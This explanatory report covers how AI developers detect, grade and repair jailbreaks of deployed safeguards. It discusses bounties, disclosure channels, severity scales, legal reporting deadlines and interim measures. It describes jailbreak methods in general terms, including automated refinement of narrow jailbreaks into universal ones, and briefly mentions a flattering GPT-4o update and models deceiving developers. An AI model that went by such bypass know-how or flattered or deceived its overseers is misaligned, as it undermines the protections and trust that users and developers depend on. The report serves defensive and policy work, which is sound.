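# Repairing deployed AI safeguards after they are broken: time to patch, exposure and cost

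## What a broken safeguard is and how repair time is counted

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run large language models on servers and let the public use them through apps and programming interfaces. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help, such as help making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. People constantly look for ways around safeguards, some to misuse the model and others for a reward or out of curiosity, and some succeed. Any way around a safeguard is a bypass, and a bypass that works through prompting is a jailbreak. A developer that learns of a bypass has to repair the safeguard while the service keeps running. The measured repair time depends on what broke and on when counting starts.

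### The layers around a served model

Developers stack several safeguards so that a request that gets past one still meets another. In refusal training, they train the model itself to decline harmful requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI models that block requests or answers they judge harmful. In an October 2024 plan on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes a classifier that updates its score for an answer while the model is still writing, so that users wait less. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a later design that screens all traffic with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This design adds about 1% to computing costs.

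Monitoring uses slower, more thorough classifiers to review conversations after they happen, which is too late to stop an answer but can reveal a jailbreak in use. Access controls determine who gets which version of the service. For instance, a vetted biology laboratory may use a model with the blocking classifiers off. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 Risk Report that one life-sciences company could hold up to 10,000 such exemptions, that a few hundred other users had them, and that there was a separate product for people with US security clearances.

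Refusal training fails when the model answers a request it should decline. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that widely known jailbreaks get around the refusals of most models, so much of the protection depends on classifiers. A classifier fails when it scores a harmful exchange as harmless or when it is not running. Anthropic regards an outage that lets harmful answers through as similar to a period when a universal jailbreak is available, but worse.

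Monitoring failures are hard to notice because a missed warning looks the same as having nothing to warn about. Monitoring can also produce warnings that are hard to act on, and by February 2026 Anthropic had given it lower priority for that reason. Access controls fail when the wrong person gets an exemption, either by using a stolen key or by passing vetting they should have failed.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

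A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow one works for only a few. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that also leave the model's answers detailed and correct. In its 2025 safeguards report, it reasons that a person without specialist training who wanted to build a biological or chemical weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a single answer would not help them much. The company says it is unsure of this, since somebody might get a usable plan in one session and carry it out alone.

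Definitions of "universal" vary. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary by Ben Hayum for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. A jailbreak that works across biology requests but in no other domain is clearly universal by Anthropic's definition but borderline by Hayum's.

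Universal jailbreaks have been much harder to find, though that may be changing. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which participants tried to get a model protected by early classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they each needed at least three more hours for the last. Anthropic later deployed different classifiers, and attack methods have improved since the challenge. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results concern different companies' systems, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

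A narrow jailbreak may also be the start of a universal one. Government testers from the United States and Britain built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak until it was effective and universal, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A developer that receives a report of a narrow jailbreak therefore knows what the finder achieved, but much less about what a more persistent person could do with it. People can also dispute whether a jailbreak is narrow, as they did in June 2026, when US officials restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow.

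### Why the repair differs from a software patch

Programmers can usually repair an ordinary security flaw by correcting a faulty piece of code. Once a machine has the corrected version, the old attack stops working there, and most other functions are unaffected. Jailbreaks seldom result from a faulty line of code, because a model or classifier learns from examples roughly where the boundary lies between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Better examples make that boundary more accurate, but as CNAS notes, no model generalises perfectly, so some harmful requests will always be mistaken for ones to answer. The usual repair is to collect or generate examples of the new jailbreak and retrain the classifier with them.

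The result is a lower attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Anthropic measured this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

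That is a twentyfold improvement, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If every attempt had the same independent 0.53% chance of success, a person who made 200 attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic thinks a weapon-builder would need dozens of such answers, so this calculation is only an illustration. But because some attempts can still succeed after a repair, somebody has to decide how low the success rate must go before the safeguard counts as fixed.

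Repairs also affect people who mean no harm. In the same test, the classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic expected to reverse some of this increase by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

One advantage of retraining a classifier over patching software is that the retrained classifier may also stop jailbreaks nobody has reported, whereas a software patch generally closes only the flaw its author had in mind. Anthropic's test provides some evidence of this, since the classifier trained on older attacks did well against newer ones. In February 2026 Anthropic added that many of the universal jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses, so repairing one might also block others not yet discovered.

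Some failures are ordinary software faults. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the cause was a flag meant for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Repairing a fault like this requires no retraining, but this one was hard to notice because the logs that would have revealed it were missing.

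### Seven moments and three durations

A developer that says it fixed a jailbreak in two days may be right and still leave out most of the time people could use the jailbreak. The table accounts for the rest of that time by listing seven moments in the history of a bypass, with dates from an invented case.

| Moment | Invented example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Someone first finds the bypass | A hobbyist discovers a universal jailbreak and keeps it private | 1 March |
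| Someone who might misuse it can use it | The hobbyist shares it in a closed chat group | 4 March |
| The developer learns of it | A member of the group reports it for a reward | 25 March |
| An interim measure takes effect | The developer suspends the accounts it can see using the jailbreak | 25 March |
| A fix is ready | Engineers finish training and testing a new classifier | 26 March |
| The fix runs on the main service | The developer switches its own app and interface to the new classifier | 27 March |
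| The last copy in use has the fix | A cloud company that also sells access to the model installs it | 13 April |

Time to patch runs from the developer's learning of the bypass to a fix running on its main service. Here that is 25 to 27 March, or two days. Rollout time runs from that first deployment until the last copy in use has the fix, which takes another 17 days. The exposure window opens when someone who might misuse the bypass can use it and closes when it no longer works on any copy. In the example it lasts from 4 March to 13 April, 40 days in all. When the moments fall in this order, the durations add up:

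exposure window = time in circulation before the developer knows + time to patch + rollout time

With the numbers filled in, the equation is 40 = 21 + 2 + 17. The engineers worked hardest during the two days in the middle, which make up a twentieth of the window. Halving that time would have shortened the window to 39 days, while getting the report a week earlier would have shortened it to 33.

The moments can also coincide or come in a different order. If the developer's own red team finds the jailbreak, the developer knows of it from the start, and the exposure window may never open. If someone reports a jailbreak privately and nobody else discovers it before the last copy has the fix, the exposure window is zero, even if the repair took a month. If the finder intends to misuse the bypass, the window opens on the day of discovery. An interim measure, which limits harm before the lasting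 fix is ready, closes the window early only if it stops the bypass on every copy. Suspending a few accounts does not close it, because others in the chat group can still use the bypass. Old copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may stay in use indefinitely, so the last moment in the table may never come.

The window is a crude measure in one way, because it counts every day equally. After 27 March, the jailbreak in the example works only through the cloud company, which may have a small share of the users. But people who want to misuse the model have good reason to switch to the cloud company, since the jailbreak still works there.

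Exposure can also last much longer than the repair in real cases. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. By the company's account, which The Next Web reported, it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the flaw the same day. The access path had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it had given access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers.

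### Repair speed as a requirement in developers' policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023. The 2025 version describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. For models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain weapons of mass destruction, that version required Anthropic to show that any compromise of the deployed system would be "identified and remediated promptly enough" to keep the system from meaningfully adding to an adversary's ability to cause catastrophe. Examples of this "rapid remediation" included rapid patching, reporting to the police and keeping logs.

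The criterion measures speed against what an adversary could do in the meantime and sets no specific number of days. It covers identifying a compromise as well as remedying it, so the weeks before the developer knows about the compromise also count. In May 2025, Anthropic supported its claim to meet the standard with the retraining test and a plan in which classifier adjustments could often be ready in one to ten days.

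The policy now in force no longer has the criterion. Anthropic rewrote the document in February 2026, and version 3.4, effective from July, was still listed as the latest on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The closest passage in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for restrictions on the model or measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations of the usage rules, together with a strong case that jailbreakers cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around them. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company expects to meet but does not commit to following unilaterally. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and names classifiers, access controls and several ways of finding jailbreaks, but it does not mention how fast it will repair protections that are broken.

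Anthropic says it moved away from fixed lists of controls because they proved "overly rigid". That doesn't explain well why it dropped the "promptly enough" criterion, which required an outcome but left the method open. The word "sustainably" in the new wording preserves part of that criterion, because a jailbreak that stops working within days is hard to sustain. Still, a developer with strong classifiers and a slow repair team could satisfy the new wording more easily than the old.

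Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has headings for five kinds of change to the policy since February, none of which is remediation. Rapid response remains part of the company's practice. In February, Anthropic listed the factors that determine how it responds to a jailbreak, including how widely known the jailbreak is and how a fix would affect legitimate users, but this time it gave no range of days.

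OpenAI treats repairing broken safeguards as incident response. The section on critical safety incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers detection, triage, investigation, mitigation and external reporting. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places incident response and disclosure alongside its layers of protection. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August 2026 announcement of the rewrite came with a detection target: new monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, using about 20% more computation. The monitoring covers the training of OpenAI's most capable models and the use of its Astra model with tools.

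The closest parallel to Anthropic's old criterion is in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a paper from AISI, a government institute. The paper describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough. Because new bypasses will appear after release, the developer keeps a running estimate of risk, for example from a programme that rewards people for finding jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the deployment "in a timely manner". As in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the acceptable delay depends on the risk that builds up while the bypass still works. AISI offers this as one possible argument, and developers are not required to adopt it.

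## Learning of a bypass and deciding how urgent it is

In the invented case above, people could use the jailbreak for 21 days before the developer heard of it, longer than the repair and rollout combined. Real developers learn of bypasses from their own monitoring, investigators who follow criminals, government testers, people they pay to look for bypasses, and strangers. Each source has its own delay before time to patch begins. Someone at the company then has to confirm the report and decide how urgent it is. If the developer starts measuring time to patch only after that decision, the figure it reports will be too short.

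### Monitoring, threat intelligence and government testing

Monitoring can reveal a bypass within minutes or hours of its use, and it gives engineers a transcript to work from. But somebody has to use the bypass first, so if that person meant harm, the exposure window opened before the alert. OpenAI's target of an alert within 30 minutes covers only part of the delay, because a person still has to read the alert and recognise a new jailbreak. The delay has no limit where monitoring is not running, as was the case on Anthropic's contractor platforms until April 2026.

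Threat intelligence, the study of what criminals, spies and armed groups are doing, is probably the slowest way for a developer to learn of a jailbreak. Attackers must obtain the jailbreak, use or discuss it, and be detected before the developer hears of it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack planning.

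Companies that share information about a bypass can spare others the same wait. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use this channel.

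Government testers can remove the delay altogether. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release, so a developer can repair what they find before the public has access. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar arrangement in 2025, when the company invited private researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed.

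Officials may also hear of a bypass before the developer has the details. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers about a bypass of Fable 5 reached the US government within days of the model's release. According to CNAS, Anthropic said that only "verbal evidence" supported the claim. A developer can learn from a verbal description that it has a problem, but its engineers cannot easily reproduce a jailbreak from one.

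In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. CNAS recommends a standing process in which staff at CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and coordinate who is told about it. This would help a developer that does not know its model shares a weakness with a rival's. It would also add a delay if officials finished their tests before passing the report on.

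### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is now $35,000 under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, compared seven companies in mid-2025 and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI has since run one for biology. The table compares these two companies' bounties with an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic opened in mid-2026.

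| Programme | Top reward | What counts | Who can report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | $35,000 | New universal jailbreaks that give detailed help with biological threats | Accepted applicants, all year | Agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | $25,000 | A universal jailbreak that clears all five test questions, on GPT-5.5 in one desktop app | Accepted applicants, for about three months | Agreement covers all findings and communications |
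| Anthropic, cyber | None | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement; finder coordinates the timing of publication with Anthropic |

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model, behind the same classifiers that protect the public version. They try to extract answers to a set of harmful questions that Anthropic shares only with them. The company pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, using an internal rubric and its own discretion to set the amount. It also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

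OpenAI has a separate safety bounty, mostly for cases in which an AI agent causes material harm. According to the forum post, the bounty excludes disallowed answers and requires a flaw to be reproducible at least half the time. A flaw that worked once in ten tries would not qualify, although a persistent attacker could still use it. By the post's count, OpenAI had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and the average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post's writer thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know of the programme or that OpenAI may be grading strictly. OpenAI pays far more in its main bug bounty, where it raised the top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

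Much of the delay in a bounty programme comes before the report. OpenAI's biology bounty requires answers to all five questions, so a participant who has three has a reason to keep working before telling anyone. That does little harm if nobody else has found the jailbreak. Grading also takes time. Anthropic's public form, opened in May 2025, told people that the company would contact them within seven days if their jailbreak worked. A week of grading would more than triple the two-day repair in the invented case if time to patch is counted from the report's arrival, but would add nothing if it is counted from the grader's decision.

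The confidentiality terms can also delay repairs at other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If the participant stays silent to be safe, that developer has to learn of the weakness some other way. Secrecy is useful before a fix because publishing a jailbreak makes it available to everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected companies.

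Anthropic's cyber programme already comes close to this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement and can report the same one to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, which is consistent with the timing, since the company opened the cyber channel after the government restricted Fable 5. There may also be a practical reason for more secrecy in biology, because defenders can often patch the software that a cyber jailbreak endangers, but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon.

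Jailbreaks that somebody has been paid to find may not all reach the developer. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme for generative AI, says in *One jailbreak made headlines* that it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the one Amazon found became news. 0DIN has a commercial interest in a high count, and the count does not measure how serious the jailbreaks were.

### Reports from outsiders

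A researcher outside the bounty programmes may have no one to report a jailbreak to. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave has personal contacts at many developers. Even so, he reports that they dispute severity, set repair timelines alone and do not guarantee that they will act.

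In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the email address listed in its bounty rules for model problems. The email included screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. If xAI's response time is measured from the email's arrival, it may still have been increasing when Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their account ten months later, but if it is measured from when an employee read and understood the report, it may never have started. Outsiders can verify only the date of the email, which is a good reason to count from receipt.

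This account covers one email to one company and comes from the sender. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that such silence may not be due to short staffing alone. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help people who sue it for negligence. This incentive is plausible, but nothing in the xAI case shows that it caused the silence.

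Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directs people to the feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers, which gave no acknowledgement, and a legal complaint form with no guarantee of action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak works in general, rather than one bad answer it produced. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

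Anthropic's retraining test suggests that a developer can sometimes achieve a lot without long-term research, but the few attacks that still succeeded support Google's view that the underlying problem will persist. Even if Google is right about the repair, it could acknowledge reports and take interim measures in the meantime. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks much like ordinary security flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it tells the developer about them before it publishes.

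### One report for several developers

Because many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, a conscientious finder may have to file the same report many times. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which presents a paper with 34 authors, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting systems and legal protection for researchers. In July 2026, members of the same community released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that without such a tool, reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

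FLARE-AI, a reporting system, was designed after a survey of 12 existing systems and consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper on the project, reports that the surveyed systems were often hard to find, and that they collected different information and used incompatible categories. FLARE-AI shows each reporter up to 30 items, depending on their earlier answers, and requires six. It then produces one machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive it.

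One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Its experts review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. If a jailbreak affects only one developer, this review is slower than a direct email that somebody reads, but if it affects ten, the process could alert nine developers that an email to one would not reach. At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so it had yet to save any time.

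Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, check who was submitting them and grade each one against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, set a limited period of secrecy while developers made repairs, and help developers share training data for their classifiers. Finders would receive a reward from a fund that the developers paid into, and they could publish their findings after the secrecy period ended.

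The clearing house would also publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. At present a developer can choose which repairs to describe and when to start counting the repair time. A clearing house that logged each report on arrival and tested the fix itself could produce figures that are comparable across developers. However, the proposal depends on developers' cooperation, and those with the slowest repairs have the least reason to cooperate.

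An open channel can also attract more reports than its staff can read. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that the code-hosting company split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. A jailbreak channel could face the same problem, since a language model can write a convincing report of a jailbreak that does not work. Anthropic's open cyber programme pays nothing, which removes one motive for sending such reports, but also for sending good ones.

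### Grading severity

Even when every report is genuine, a developer has to choose what to repair first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. Security engineers rank ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent. Soon after restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for them, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that use Anthropic's Mythos models for cyber defence are also working on the scale.

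An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same jailbreak works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
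- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to get from the known technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0.

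Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have helped attackers greatly if it had found the flaw before any other tool could, but finding it today would give them nothing because every scanner detects it. A jailbreak's severity therefore depends partly on what rival models can do, and can fall over time without any repair. Anthropic used the same reasoning in the dispute over Fable 5, when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same flaws.

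An assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the model has produced something dangerous enough to need its own response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the jailbreak combines with other unrepaired ones to make the overall risk materially worse; or the developer has no near-term fix. The lack of a fix matters because a jailbreak that will work for three months gives attackers more opportunity than an otherwise identical one that will work for three days. Google is helping to draft this scale, on which a long repair is a reason for more urgency, but it excludes jailbreaks from its own bounty because they take long to fix.

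The floor protects against someone at the company arguing for a lower level after the calculation, but not against low scores on the axes, which the developer usually assigns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a reason to understate what outside testers find, because they like to advertise that their models withstood the testing. They propose a public rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and an appeal to an independent assessor. If a developer overruled the assessor, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics.

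CNAS proposes that the US government assess jailbreaks on four axes. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in a domain or across several domains. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Unlike Anthropic, CNAS does not add up points, and its axes apply to biology as well as hacking.

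### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to write working attack code for many common types of software flaw, and tells only the developer. The code gives a moderately skilled attacker more help than public tools do but saves an expert little time. The jailbreak works only in single exchanges and takes skilled prompting and many retries. The scores below are rough judgements.

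| What the assessor considers | CJS draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain: medium | Unlocks: medium |
| Range of tasks | Breadth: high | Universality: medium, since it works in one domain |
| Effort and skill needed | Ease of weaponization: low | No separate axis |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth: low |
| Who can get it | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: low |

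On either scale, the repair is important but not an emergency. If someone posts the full prompt online the next day, discoverability rises from zero to its maximum and diffusion reaches its maximum too, even though the model and the jailbreak have not changed. A developer that scores a report only when it arrives would miss this change. The developer may also be wrong about who has the jailbreak, since attackers do not announce their discoveries.

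Other changes affect the two scales differently. If the researcher gets the jailbreak to work in long agent tasks, its score rises directly on CNAS's depth axis, while an assessor using Anthropic's draft would have to reflect the change in capability gain or ease of weaponization. If engineers find that retraining the classifier does not stop the jailbreak, an assessor using Anthropic's draft can raise the level, but none of CNAS's axes covers the difficulty of repair. A developer deciding what to fix first needs to know how hard the repair is more than an official deciding how dangerous a jailbreak is today.

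The scales may still converge. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

### Deadlines for acting and for reporting

A severity level speeds up a repair only if it commits someone to act by a certain time. Anthropic has made such a commitment for the most severe class of jailbreak, promising to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. The company also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

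Anthropic's promise sets a deadline for starting interim measures but not for the lasting fix. The deadline runs from when a report is confirmed, not from when it is received. Round-the-clock staffing should speed up confirmation, but Anthropic gave no maximum time for it. The announcement also sets no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks, which will probably make up most of those reported.

Some laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE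 Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. As published in July 2025, the code sets a deadline for the first report of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

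A jailbreak alone would often trigger none of these deadlines. Most of California's categories, like the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, require that someone has already been harmed. The main exception in California is a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If a researcher privately reported a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and nobody had misused it, the developer would probably have no legal duty to tell California or the European Commission.

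None of these three sets of rules, as enacted or published, contains a deadline for the repair. The European code requires a final report within 60 days after the company resolves an incident but does not limit how long the company may take to resolve it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that a clearing house could make mandatory fix timelines possible.

California's law could still make a repair deadline binding if a developer set one for itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A developer that included a repair deadline in its framework would therefore take on a legal risk that its competitors could avoid by leaving one out.

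## Limiting harm before the fix is ready

After a developer confirms that a jailbreak is serious, its engineers may still need days to build a lasting fix. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness to take weeks to months to fix. Until then, the developer can use interim measures, most of which protect against harm by taking something away from users.

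Programmers made the same trade-off long before language models. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) studied security flaws in five open-source programs and found that patches arrived an average of 52 days after disclosure. Until then, users could sometimes protect themselves by changing a setting to stop the faulty code from running. In a similar sample that included Internet Explorer and Microsoft Office, such a setting existed for only 25.2% of flaws.

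Talos is a tool that adds an off switch to individual functions in a program. When a function is switched off, the program skips it and behaves as if the function had failed. These switches could neutralise 75.1% of potential flaws, and in 71.3% of those cases the program lost little other functionality. To use one, a programmer needs to know which function contains the flaw, but not what caused it. As an interim measure against jailbreaks, an AI developer can likewise block suspicious requests before it understands why its safeguards missed them.

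### Eight measures, from mildest to most drastic

Developers publish few figures on how quickly interim measures take effect, so most of the times below are estimates that assume the developer has already built the necessary controls.

| Measure | Time to take effect | What it stops | What it misses | Whom it inconveniences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known pattern of text | Minutes to hours | Copies of a published prompt | Reworded versions | The few people who use the same text harmlessly |
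| Add an instruction or learned prefix | Hours | Some requests the model would have answered | Persistent attackers, especially if it is only an instruction | Possibly everyone, through slightly worse answers |
| Lower a classifier's threshold | Minutes to hours | Harmful requests that scored just under the old threshold | Harmful requests that score very low | People with harmless requests in the same domain |
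| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | Minutes to hours | Help that only the stronger model can give | Requests the classifier does not flag | The same people, who still get an answer |
| Suspend accounts | Minutes after detection | Known abusers | New accounts and undetected users | People suspended by mistake |
| Switch off a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Misuse that depends on the feature | All other misuse | Everyone who uses the feature |
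| Limit access to verified users | Hours if a verification system exists, otherwise weeks | Anonymous misuse | Verified people who misuse the model, and stolen accounts | Everyone who has not been through verification |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to about a day | All use through the developer's service | Copies the developer does not control | Every user |

The order roughly reflects how much each affected person loses, not how many people are affected. A lower threshold can disrupt thousands of harmless users, while suspending one account may disrupt only the attacker.

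### Pattern filters and instructions

A pattern filter is most useful when someone has posted a jailbreak online and many people are copying it word for word. In 2025, Anthropic listed such filters among the defenses it might add if public jailbreaks became too common. They delay attackers only briefly, because rewording the prompt is enough to get past them.

A developer can also change the system prompt, the text it places before every conversation to guide the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, though the problem was not a jailbreak. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on a Friday and realised by Sunday that the model had become far too flattering. It changed the system prompt late that night, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took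 about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, compared leaked copies of the two prompts and showed that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone.

The new instruction worked quickly in this case partly because nobody was trying to defeat it. Instructions are much weaker against people who are.

### A learned prefix

A developer can also train an instruction instead of writing it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a way to correct safety problems between major releases of a model. A language model converts each token, or piece of text, into a list of numbers. The patch is 50 extra lists, which correspond to no actual words, placed before the lists for the user's text. For LLaMA-2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, that adds about 200,000 trainable numbers, or 0.003% of the model's parameters. The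 model itself does not change, so its operator can easily remove the patch.

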